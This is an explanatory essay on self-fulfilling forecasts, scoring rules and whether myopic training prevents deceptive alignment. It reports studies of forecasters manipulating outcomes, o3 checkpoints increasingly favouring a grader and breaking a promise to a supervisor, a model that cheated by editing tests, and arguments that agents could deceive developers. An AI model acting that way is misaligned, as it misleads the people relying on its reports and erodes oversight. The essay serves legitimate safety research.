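The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a run on an imaginary bank, according to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009). Depositors hear that the bank is in trouble, and their withdrawals ruin it.

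Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability r that a bank will fail this week, and the depositors' reaction makes the true chance of failure

p(r) = 0.1 + 0.8r.

The expected Brier loss is then 0.1 + 0.6r − 0.6r². The table splits it into the part due to the outcome's uncertainty, p(r)(1 − p(r)), and the part due to misreporting, (r − p(r))².

| Report | True chance of failure | Loss from uncertainty | Loss from misreporting | Total |
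|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.0025 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Only a report of 0.5 matches the probability it produces, but it has the worst expected score. Reports of 0 and 1 tie for the best, although each is off by ten percentage points. This happens even though the Brier rule is proper, because the report affects the outcome.

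The score also gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the report that protects the bank. If depositors reacted slightly more strongly, so that a report of 1 (certain failure) made failure 95% likely, that report would score better than any other.

A learner that ignores its own influence behaves differently. Suppose it publishes 0.9 for many similar banks and 82% of them fail. It then publishes 0.82 for the next group, and 75.6% of those fail. Each round moves the forecast a fifth of the remaining distance toward 0.5, where its probabilities are accurate but its expected score is the worst available.

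A slope of 0.8 is steep. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, argues that forecasts influence outcomes most in finance, because their readers are also the main people who determine the outcome. Elections are harder to assess, because donors and journalists respond to polls, debates and market prices at the same time. A Mars forecast probably has a much gentler slope than a bank forecast, because most of its readers have little influence on the outcome.

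Forecasts can also come true this way when nobody chose them for that purpose. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026), 201 people played five rounds of a game with two boxes. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an "AI system" had predicted that the player would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that the player would take both. The system gave some players the "only Box B" prediction every round and the others the "both boxes" prediction, regardless of how they played. Its accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, because the players changed their behaviour.

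The rise came from the players who were predicted to take both boxes. Their Box B was always empty, so they may simply have learned that taking both boxes paid $1 and taking one paid nothing. That makes the result weaker evidence of deference to AI, but the experiment is still a reasonable model of a bank run, where the forecast also changes which choice pays more.

### The same incentive in front of a panel

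Now suppose a panel reads the forecast and immediately votes on whether the event will happen. If the forecast is r, the panel votes yes with probability 0.1 + 0.8r. The developer scores the forecast against the vote, with yes as 1 and no as 0. The arithmetic is the same as before, so reports of 0 and 1 are again the best, and 0.5 is the worst. Whether the question is about a bank this week or Mars in 2060, the forecaster gains by making the vote more predictable, and it gets the reward within minutes.

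The result changes if the panel writes down a probability instead of voting. If the forecaster reports r and the panel writes down 0.1 + 0.8r, the forecaster's loss is the squared difference between the two, (0.2r − 0.1)². This is zero at r = 0.5 and 0.01 at r = 0 or 1, so 0.5 becomes the best report. Without a yes-or-no vote, the forecaster can no longer gain by making the vote less uncertain. Under later-forecast scoring, 0.5 is also the best report if tomorrow's market price averages 0.1 + 0.8r and its random variation doesn't depend on r.

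This removes the incentive to exaggerate but doesn't make the answer informative. The panel might have said 0.15 if it hadn't read the forecast, but the forecaster reports 0.5 because a panel that reads 0.5 will also say 0.5. If the panel copied whatever it read, every report would get a perfect score.

Immediate scoring therefore shifts the forecaster's influence from the event to the judge. This is an improvement if only the panel reads the forecast, since swaying a vote does less damage than ruining a bank. But if the developer publishes the report of 1 that swayed the panel, the depositors read it too, and the bank fails nine times out of ten, even if the forecaster never considered the depositors.

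### Can a better scoring rule make the forecaster honest?

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied forecasts that affect their own outcomes. They call a self-consistent report a *fixed point* and treat it as honest, so 0.5 is the only honest report in the bank example.

They first prove that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one fixed point in which some other report scores better. This can happen even when a change in the report moves the true probability by a smaller amount. They also show that if one draws the relation between report and outcome at random, under fairly mild smoothness conditions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

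But weak influence produces only small errors. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier rule, the gap between the best report and the true probability is at most the slope of p(r) times the report's distance from 0.5. The earlier Mars forecaster, which lowered its report from 0.30 to 0.275, reaches this limit. The true probability is then 0.2975, so the gap is 0.0225, which equals the slope of 0.1 times 0.225. With a slope of 0.1, the gap cannot exceed five percentage points.

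A designer who knows an upper limit on the slope can make the gap as small as desired for yes-or-no questions. Oesterheld and colleagues do this with scoring rules in which the penalty for an error grows exponentially with the reported probability. Under one such rule, the best report in the bank example is 0.55, and the true chance is then 0.54. But the rule penalizes the same small error about 600,000 times as heavily when the true chance is near two-thirds as when it is near one-half. Training with this rule would therefore do little to teach a model to distinguish 0.45 from 0.50. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule that guarantees such a small gap has a similar imbalance.

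With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small, and the tightest bound a rule can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to the forecast's influence. The question "No settlement, a research station or a city?" already has three outcomes. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly generated influence, the average distance between the reported and true distributions was 0.10. The simulations are too simple to show how large the errors would be in practice, but they suggest that the problem isn't confined to contrived cases.

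Chan (2022) also found, in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, that strictly proper scoring rules fail to deter manipulation. Chan's model of yes-or-no forecasting adds audits, and in that model a simple class of scoring rules removes the incentive to manipulate.

The other option is to change how the forecaster learns. Oesterheld and colleagues consider procedures that adjust the report with a stop-gradient on the true probability, observe the new probability and repeat. Under suitable conditions, these procedures converge to fixed points. Prediction markets also end up close to fixed points if no single trader has much weight.

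The fixed point that a learner reaches by repeatedly refitting can depend on where it starts. In the paper's bank example, the chance of a run depends on the forecast, with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A learner that keeps refitting moves to 0.1 if it starts below 0.6, and to 0.9 if it starts above. A forecaster that instead minimizes its expected Brier loss reports 1, which has an expected loss of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest report of 0.1 or 0.9.

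### Forecasting what would happen under each decision

Publishing a forecast can make it wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example of an epidemic in which the government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above one-half. Distancing always prevents an outbreak, and without it an outbreak always occurs. A high forecast therefore prevents the outbreak it predicts, while a low forecast leads to one.

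The forecaster can avoid this problem by making two conditional forecasts, one of many cases without distancing and one of few cases with it. Both remain correct whatever the government does. Boeken and colleagues show that conditioning works this way when the forecast affects the outcome only through the variable named in the condition, and nothing else affects both that variable and the outcome. For the bank, the variable might be the share of deposits that people withdraw.

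But conditional forecasts create a new incentive to misreport, because the forecaster can influence which condition comes true. Suppose a regulator is choosing between two plans to rescue the bank. Plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has a 25% chance. If the forecaster is honest, the regulator picks A and the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster gives A only a 20% chance, the regulator picks B, so the false forecast about A is never tested and the expected loss falls to about 0.19. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can't rule out such misreporting in general.

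One of their remedies is to score the forecaster only on the misreporting term, which in the original bank example is 0.01 for a report of 1 and 0 for a report of 0.5. The developer can't observe this term directly but can estimate it without bias from two or more outcomes produced under the same forecast. That could work for a hundred similar banks, but not for the Mars question, which will have only one outcome, in 2060.

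*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes scoring two or more forecasters against each other. Each forecaster's score is its ordinary score minus the average score of the others, so the scores add up to zero. A more predictable outcome helps all of them equally, so the benefit cancels out and a forecaster can gain only by being more accurate than the others.

In the rescue example, suppose two forecasters both claim that plan A has a 20% chance, and the regulator goes by the most favourable forecast for each plan. The regulator chooses B, both forecasters are right about B, and both score zero. If one of them switches to the honest 50%, the regulator chooses A. The honest forecaster then beats the other by an average of (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09, so the shared lie is unstable.

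Hudson proves that with this scoring and a suitable decision rule, the regulator always gets the best plan and honest forecasts about it. Among scoring rules that don't favour particular outcomes, only zero-sum rules can guarantee this, so developers are unlikely to adopt one by accident.

The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities and that each takes the others' reports as given. Two copies of one model might not take each other's reports as given. If each assumes that the other will make the same choice, as a superrational agent would, each expects a score of zero whatever it reports and has no incentive to be honest. The method also needs a decision-maker who follows a known rule, so it doesn't fit a case where thousands of depositors decide separately. Finally, the actions have to be described in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts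 about restaurants but not dishes, which leaves the forecaster free to influence what the professor orders.

Hudson tested the method in a small simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let the effect of the models' predictions on the decision influence their training. Ordinary training made the models more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Zero-sum training avoided both problems. In one version, it also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and did so faster than training in which predictions had no influence on the decision. Hudson hasn't yet shown this in a realistic setting, where forecasters would have different information.

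### Calibration can be a poor goal

Since 2020, machine-learning researchers have studied these effects under the name *performative prediction*, which covers any prediction that alters what it predicts. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), researchers look for algorithms whose models perform well on the data that those models bring about. The bank forecaster that reports 1 succeeds by that standard, since no report has a lower expected loss, but a safety researcher would call the same behaviour manipulation.

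*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a learner can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however the forecasts influence the outcomes. This seems to contradict *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026), which concludes that self-defeating reactions sometimes make prediction impossible. In a standard example of such a reaction, an economist forecasts a glut of wheat, so farmers plant something else.

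The two conclusions are compatible because Perdomo allows the forecaster to randomize and judges it by averages. In the epidemic example, it could report 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half. Case numbers would then be high after half of its forecasts, so it would pass any calibration test too coarse to separate 0.49 from 0.51, even though each individual forecast would be badly wrong about what follows it.

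Perdomo also shows that calibrated forecasts can both have the highest expected loss of any available forecasts and explain none of the variation in outcomes. The 0.5 report in the bank example has this flaw. It is calibrated, but it gives the bank a 50% chance of survival, when a report of 0 would have given it a 90% chance.

### Is the forecaster that reports 1 myopic?

The forecaster that reports 1 because of its effect on depositors is myopic under some definitions but not others. The same is true of the learner that drifts to 0.5.

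| Definition | Reports 1 to make failure more certain | Refits to past frequencies and reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Episode-level myopia | Myopic | Myopic |
| Per-step myopia | Myopic | Myopic |
| Cognitive myopia | Not myopic, since it reasons about the depositors' reaction | Myopic, if it only copies past frequencies |
| Consequence-blindness | Not blind | Blind |
| Consequence-invariant training | Depends on how the developer trained it | Not satisfied across rounds |

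The forecaster that reports 1 passes the first two tests because its whole gain, a drop in loss from 0.25 to 0.10, is in the score for its current answer. A developer who perfectly verified either kind of myopia would therefore still approve it. The test results are the same in the panel version, where the panel takes the place of the depositors.

The learner is consequence-blind, but its training fails the test for consequence invariance because its published reports change how many banks fail, and those failures determine its next update.

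Whether the forecaster that reports 1 passes that test depends on how it was trained. If the developer rewarded it for published forecasts about banks, its training wasn't consequence-invariant. But a forecaster trained only on old questions could behave the same way if it had learned to search for high-scoring answers and applied that search once it knew it could affect the outcome. Hudson lists this among four ways a model might learn to exploit its influence without being directly trained to do so. In the other three, the model contains such a search by design, selection among competing models favours those that exploit their influence, or developers build powerful models by some method other than gradient updates.

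### Harm without a motive

A consequence-blind forecaster can still settle on a self-consistent report that does a lot of damage. On the curve with three fixed points, a learner that starts at 0.7 moves to 0.9, and 90% of the banks it forecasts for then fail. If it had started at 0.5, only 10% would have failed.

Hubinger accepted that a predictor that ignored consequences could produce self-fulfilling prophecies, but wasn't very concerned as long as the selection among them was "non-adversarial", meaning that no deceptive system was choosing. This is a good reason to worry less about the worst cases, because a hostile forecaster could search thousands of self-consistent forecasts for the one that gave it the most power, while a learner that ignores consequences reaches whichever one is nearby. Influencing one bank also doesn't help such a learner influence the next.

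The objection is that ordinary harm doesn't require an adversary and this kind is unusually hard to notice. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, point out that a self-fulfilling prophecy produces no error signal. They describe police software that predicts high crime in an area. The police send more patrols, which record more crime, and the records appear to confirm the prediction. People rarely hold anyone accountable for a prediction that came true, so the mistake can persist through many rounds of retraining.

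*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) addresses a similar problem in medicine. If a model predicts that a group of patients will die, and doctors therefore stop offering a treatment that would have saved some of them, the resulting deaths make the model look accurate.

Hubinger's reply works against a forecaster that chooses forecasts for their effects, but it doesn't show that a blind forecaster's predictions are safe to publish. Developers usually find mistakes by comparing forecasts with outcomes, but that fails here because publishing a forecast can make it come true. A better test is to withhold some forecasts at random. If 90% of banks fail after the developer publishes a forecast of 0.9, and only 15% fail when the developer keeps the same forecast private, publication is causing most of the failures. A developer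 with forecasts for hundreds of similar banks could run this test in a few weeks, but it can't be run on the Mars forecast because there is only one.

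## What do experiments show about the forecaster that training produces?

Rewarding each forecast separately makes the training signal myopic, but the trained forecaster may still not be myopic. Researchers have looked for this mismatch in very small learners and in language models that predict text or solve coding tasks. No one seems to have published tests on a language model trained to forecast, so the evidence about the 2060 forecaster is indirect.

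### A dilemma against one's own past

In the classic experiments, from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), a simple agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
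|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did at the previous step, defecting raises its current reward by 0.5 but lowers its next reward by 1. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so only the current reward should have counted and the agent should have learned to defect. If it learned to cooperate, training had produced an agent that gives up reward now for more later.

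With REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, the agents almost always learned to defect. *Population-based training* adds a second layer of selection. Many agents learn in parallel, and at regular intervals a program overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each agent's own learning still had γ = 0.

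Selection after several steps can favour agents whose earlier cooperation has already raised their scores. But cooperation also persisted when the program selected after every step. Suppose all agents cooperate and earn 0, then one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5 the first time, so the program may copy it. After that it earns −0.5, because its previous move was a defection, and the program replaces it with a cooperator. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time, so cooperators tend to have better scores.

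The same correlation can mislead an agent even without selection. In *Q-learning*, the agent keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. If its previous moves were evenly mixed, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the agent tends to repeat its last move, so many of its defections follow defections and most of its cooperations follow cooperations. When it occasionally defects after cooperating, it earns a reward of 0.5, which raises its estimate for defecting. It then defects a few more times at −0.5 each, and the estimate falls again. In 10 of 30 runs, both estimates stayed near −0.07 and the agent cooperated most of the time. In the other 20, it learned to defect.

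In these Q-learning runs, the researchers gave the agent a false memory of losing 0.5 by defecting and set its previous move to cooperation. Without this setup, it always learned to defect. The result therefore proves that γ = 0 can fail to produce short-sighted behaviour, but doesn't measure how often this happens. Once cooperation started, it lasted, even in runs of 50,000 steps.

Each agent in the REINFORCE and population experiments was a single number that set its probability of defecting. Such an agent can't represent the future, so it is cognitively myopic and contains no plan that an inspector could find. Selection can still make it behave as if it were investing in the next round.

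### The same test with predictions

A second experiment by Krueger and colleagues is closer to forecasting. A learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, and its loss is the squared error. Each number has an average of 0, so the best prediction for both is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 at the next step. Predicting above 0.5 adds at least 0.25 to the expected loss now and lowers the loss later, much as the forecaster in the Monday and Tuesday example could report 0.40 instead of 0.30 to get an easier question the next day.

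Ordinary training passed this test too, with predictions that stayed near 0. With population-based training and large populations, the learners often pushed the prediction above 0.5. The loss was still measured the same way, and the only change was an added step that kept the learners with the lowest loss at the end of each interval.

They then simulated a news service in which a program predicted what each user would click. By design, showing an article increased the user's interest in similar articles and changed how likely that type of user was to come back. Population-based training with 20 programs improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. The extra change appeared only in programs with accuracy above 60%, so a learner that passes this kind of test while it is weak might fail once it is stronger.

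Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A forecaster that distorted its report on Monday would move to another simulated market on Tuesday, and a different forecaster would get the question that the distortion had made easier. Swapping reduced cooperation in the dilemma to nearly the level without selection, although cooperation remained as high as 20% with ten learners and selection at every step. Swapping didn't help in the news simulation. It also requires copies of the environment that don't influence each other, and these don't exist for a forecast about Mars published in the real world.

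The risk shown in these experiments applies mainly when developers compare several versions of a forecaster on live questions and keep the best, because no answer can make an old question easier. None of the systems tested could work out for itself that distorting an answer now would help it later.

### Preparing for words still to come

Language models first learn by predicting the next word fragment in existing text. Each prediction has its own loss, and training on that loss also adjusts a transformer's computations at earlier fragments to improve the later prediction. Researchers can measure how much this matters by blocking those adjustments and seeing how much worse the model becomes.

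In the informal runs at Conjecture, blocking hurt performance more in larger models. According to *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, the researchers tuned the training settings separately for ordinary and blocked models, so poor settings are less likely to explain the trend.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two reasons why a model's early computations might help it later. In *pre-caching*, the model does work that is useless for the current fragment because the result will be useful later. In *breadcrumbs*, the work that helps most with the current fragment also happens to help with later ones. Blocking the adjustments removes the incentive for pre-caching but leaves the breadcrumbs.

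The first experiment used an artificial task in which pre-caching was very useful. The model read a series of random numbers and occasionally had to multiply ten earlier ones by 10 and output the sum of their sines. This is easy if the model calculates each sine as the number arrives, even though it isn't useful yet. In the most extreme version, the model needed the sum at only 1% of positions, so each sine had about a 90% chance of never being useful. The ordinary model learned to calculate them anyway. Its loss across the four versions was between 0.003 and 0.096, while the blocked model's was between 0.97 and 1.26. Always answering 0 would have given a loss of 1.26.

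The effect was much smaller in ordinary English. The normal version of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, had a loss of 3.28. The blocked version had a loss of 3.40, which means it typically gave the correct next fragment about 11% less probability. A version that couldn't use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so most of the benefit of earlier computation came from breadcrumbs.

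Wu and colleagues also estimated how much accuracy the ordinary model loses on the current fragment by preparing for later ones. They trained a model that received the ordinary model's earlier computations but used all its own for the current fragment. It reached 3.26, an improvement of only 0.02. So if each fragment is a step, GPT-2 departs from per-step myopia, but only slightly. In tests on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more in larger models. Those runs started from models already trained in the ordinary way, which may have come to rely on preparation, so the results could exaggerate how much blocking it reduces accuracy.

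In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained tiny models on simple children's stories and found a far larger gap, with a loss of 3.29 for blocked models and 2.53 for ordinary ones. A blocked model typically gave the correct fragment less than half as much probability as an ordinary model did. It still learned grammar about as well, so it was apparently worse at something more complex, such as keeping track of its place in the story. Size alone evidently doesn't determine how much a model gains from preparation.

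Rofin and colleagues also identified what they call *circuit sharing*, which blocking doesn't prevent. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a calculation learned because it helps at one position will also run at positions where it doesn't. Blocking therefore removes one way that training rewards preparing for later fragments, but the model may still run calculations that aren't for the current one.

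Finding information about later words inside a model doesn't show that training put it there for later use. Rofin and colleagues found that in Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters, the internal features most useful for predicting up to five fragments further ahead tended to be ones that mainly helped predict the next fragment. They consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, the hypothesis that features learned for predicting the next fragment also happen to help with later ones.

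Other recent studies look for plans inside trained models. *ParaScopes* (2025) says that some of the strongest evidence of planning comes from tracing a model's computations as it wrote rhyming poems. *Where's the Plan?* also used rhymes, and found that models store a coming rhyme without relying on it. The one exception was Gemma-3-27B, which did rely on it, and five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the effect. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained to find paths through a network held a lot of information about later steps, while in models trained on an artificial grammar this information declined steadily with distance. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports a steep decline with distance in a Llama and a Qwen model, although both became more predictable as their own output accumulated.

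All of this planning takes place within one piece of text. For a forecaster that reasons in writing before it gives a probability, such planning would mean preparing the final number while still setting out the evidence. A developer would presumably welcome that. None of these studies tested whether a model gives one answer that scores worse so that another scores better.

### Predicting the judge instead of the event

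Reinforcement learning can also train a model to predict the output of the process that scores it, instead of the event it is asked about. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of a Mars settlement, but the panel scoring the forecast believes the chance is 30%. The developer uses the squared distance from the panel's number as the loss. A forecaster that reports 0.10 has a loss of 0.04, while one that has learned to predict the panel reports 0.30 and has a loss of zero. On questions where the panel is right, the two forecasters give the same answers and get the same scores.

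Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a way to tell two such systems apart by changing what a model believes about its grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They worked with coding models, but the method doesn't depend on code.

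The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. For one copy, the documents described an automated grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared how often each style appeared. If both copies shifted toward the grader's preferred style, the model was putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'. The preferences had to conflict because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that users shared it and change its style to please them.

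Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They tested three harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set the grader's preferences against those of users and OpenAI's leadership, and against a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the later versions followed the grader's preferences more than the early ones did. The models' choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the shift wasn't just a general increase in responsiveness to authority.

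The result was more worrying when honesty was at stake. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job. When the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, a late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% when they said the reverse. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training.

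To check the method, the researchers trained one version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please the developer. The method identified the right target for all three on short programming tasks, but on three other sets of tasks the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. They also tested a version that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained it on coding tasks. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, the shift was only 15 points, up from 2 for the original.

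The rise during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks. Still, it is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on what it predicts will score well, and a judge-scored forecaster would have the same incentive. Such a forecaster could pass the episode-level and per-step tests without being consequence-blind, as could the earlier one that reported 0.20 to suit its panel.

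Scoring on past questions weakens the incentive, because the recorded answer nearly always matches what happened. The difference between predicting the recorded answer and predicting the event could appear when someone asks the trained forecaster about 2060. No answer has been recorded yet, so a forecaster that had learned to aim for a good score might start guessing who would grade its forecast and what they would like to hear.

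### What a direct test could establish

Most work on training forecasters has been about accuracy. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), for example, used the outcomes of events to fine-tune models on their own reasoning. Hudson's experiments with zero-sum scoring did test whether predictors exploit their influence, but in a small simulated environment and not with language models.

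A developer could adapt the Monday and Tuesday example into a direct test. One copy of a forecaster would train in a simulated market where its Monday report affects Tuesday's question, with a separate reward for each day. Another copy would train in a market without that link. If the first copy learned to report 0.40 on Monday and the second 0.30, training would have produced a forecaster that accepts a lower score on Monday to get a higher one on Tuesday.

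This would mainly test the training method, as the original dilemma did. A finished model has no discount rate to set, so the tester has to convey the goal some other way, such as by describing the payoffs in a prompt and telling the model that only the current reward counts. If the model cooperated anyway, it might have misunderstood, or it might be imitating the people in its training text, who plan ahead and often discuss the prisoner's dilemma. An unfamiliar version of the game would make imitation less likely, but it's hard to know when a game is unfamiliar enough.

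The other option is to fine-tune the finished model on the dilemma with γ = 0. This makes the goal clear, but the result depends partly on the fine-tuning. Persistent cooperation would be more informative here than in the prompted version, because each cooperative move would earn less than defecting, so training should weaken the habit of cooperating.

A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. A forecaster that reports 0.30 on Monday may care only about Monday's score, or it may care about honesty, or it may not have noticed that its report affects Tuesday. Krueger and colleagues similarly note that a learner may fail to pursue an incentive because of limited capacity, too little training or chance. They kept their tests extremely simple to make these explanations less likely, but they would become more likely again in a test of a language model in a simulated market.

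The forecaster may also recognize that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models doing this when a prompt stated the grader's preference. In one, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code in the user's style. The researchers used documents instead of prompts partly for this reason, but they aren't sure this method will keep working on more capable models, which might notice that someone has altered their beliefs. The documents could also change a model in unintended ways, and the researchers didn't compare the models' behaviour before and after on a broad range of unrelated tasks.

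Even a reliable measurement of reward-seeking wouldn't show why the forecaster seeks reward. It might seek a good mark for its own sake, or to keep developers from retraining it before it can pursue some other goal. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish these motives, and only the second is the deceptive alignment that Hubinger hoped myopia would prevent.

A variation on their method might show whether the forecaster responds to consequences beyond its current score. A developer could train one copy on documents saying that low scores lead to retraining, and another on documents saying that scores have no later effect. If only the first copy flattered the panel, it would probably be responding to those later consequences. If both flattered the panel equally, they might be optimizing only for the current score, or they might not have recalled the documents while answering. Højmark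 and colleagues found that a model could fail to recall facts in this way even if it stated them correctly when asked directly.

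## Which disputes about myopia depend on the definition?

Two researchers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a forecaster is myopic, because they might mean different things by the word. They could check this by each replacing "myopic" with the property they have in mind. If their claims no longer conflict, the disagreement was only about the word. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* notes that only some of the properties called myopia might rule out deceptive alignment, so this check matters most in arguments about deception.

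### Does myopia rule out deception?

Hubinger first hoped that myopia would at least prevent deceptive alignment. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger describe several ways myopia could fail to prevent it. They start with a button that gives an agent a reward of +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent that counts only its current reward seems bound to press the button.

But the agent may reason superrationally and treat its own choice as evidence about its predecessor's, as Tuesday's forecaster did with Monday's. It then expects 1 − 10 = −9 if it presses, because its predecessor probably pressed too, and 0 if it refrains, because its predecessor probably refrained.

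The two agents don't have to be exact copies. Let q₁ be the probability that the predecessor pressed if this agent presses, and q₀ the probability if it refrains. The expected rewards are 1 − 10q₁ and −10q₀, so the agent refrains whenever q₁ − q₀ is more than 0.1. An agent that uses causal decision theory treats q₁ and q₀ as equal because its choice can't affect the past, so it presses.

An agent may also refrain because it doesn't know which step it is in, as in the version where the penalty falls on every agent after step 1,000. Xu and Hubinger give a simpler example of the same effect. Alice and Bob, both myopic, play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 1 if both cooperate, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. If there is a 50% chance that their moves are swapped, a lone defector expects (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 it would get by cooperating. Similarly,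 an agent that can't tell training from deployment might deceive its developers if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss.

In their strangest case, an agent chooses between two buttons. STOP gives the current agent +1 and ends everything. DEFERENCE gives it −1 and gives the previous episode's agent +10. The current agent may still have reason to choose DEFERENCE, because the previous agent may be simulating it to decide whether to let it exist, and an agent that would defer is more likely to be allowed to. A deployed system that reasoned this way might serve the goals of its earlier versions.

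The single-button cases show that neither episode-level nor per-step myopia rules out deception, since the agent in them cares only about its current reward. Even cognitive myopia doesn't guarantee that an agent will press, because the argument from similar copies only requires it to think about its predecessor. A cognitively myopic agent still couldn't plan to defect later, which is the behaviour the button is meant to represent. Whether a consequence-blind agent would press depends on how consequence-blindness is defined. The verbal definition allows the agent to refrain, since its reason for refraining isn't any effect its choice will have. The formula for a consequence-blind forecaster holds everything except its output fixed, including what the predecessor did, so an agent that followed the formula would press.

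Xu and Hubinger suggest looking for a "dumb decision theory". An agent using it would defect against its copies, break any bargain with them, never doubt who it is and refuse to defer in the two-button case. It would also never turn itself into a different kind of agent or build one. Causal decision theory meets most of these requirements but not the last, because a causal agent could often do better by rewriting itself. A commenter objected to the identity requirement, since an agent can be certain who it is and also certain that it is in a simulation. Developers would have to give the agent a much more specific belief about its origins, and the commenter doubted that they could control beliefs so precisely.

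Whether myopia rules out this kind of deception depends on the definition. It does so by definition if "myopic" means "always presses the button", but not, as Hubinger accepts, if it means "has a discount rate of zero". Whether training produces systems that reason about their copies is a factual question. Another commenter on the essay guesses that common reinforcement learning methods would teach a reward-seeking system to defect against copies if its training included such situations, but would do little to reduce its uncertainty about where it is.

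Evidence can affect this argument, as it did in the discussion of *Non-myopia stories*. One commenter suggested that machine-learning researchers often doubt deceptive alignment because they expect myopia by default, since training doesn't reward a model for caring about what happens after an episode. The commenter also said that nobody had shown non-myopia without a second layer of learning, such as population-based training. A reply pointed to the Q-learning agent that sometimes learned to cooperate without a second layer. That agent is a counterexample to the commenter's second claim, but we can't infer from such a simple agent whether a language model would deceive anyone.

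### Is myopic training worth its cost?

In 2020 the alignment researcher Richard Ngo argued against myopic training, meaning reinforcement learning with a discount rate of zero. Ngo's first objection was that it makes supervision harder. If later rewards don't count towards an action, a supervisor has to score the action by predicting where it will lead. AlphaGo's developers could reward it for winning. Ngo estimated that if they had needed to understand the merits of each move first, the project would have taken years or decades longer.

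Ngo also argued that the extra work buys little safety. Let M(s, a) be the supervisor's approval of action a in situation s. For any such M, one can construct an ordinary reward that makes the same actions best for a far-sighted agent:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Suppose a supervisor gives 8 points to a forecaster's decision to consult launch records, the best next step would earn 5, and γ is 0.9. The equivalent reward is 8 − 4.5 = 3.5. A far-sighted forecaster adds the 4.5 it expects from the next step and also values the decision at 8. If planning helps one forecaster find the best action, it helps the other too.

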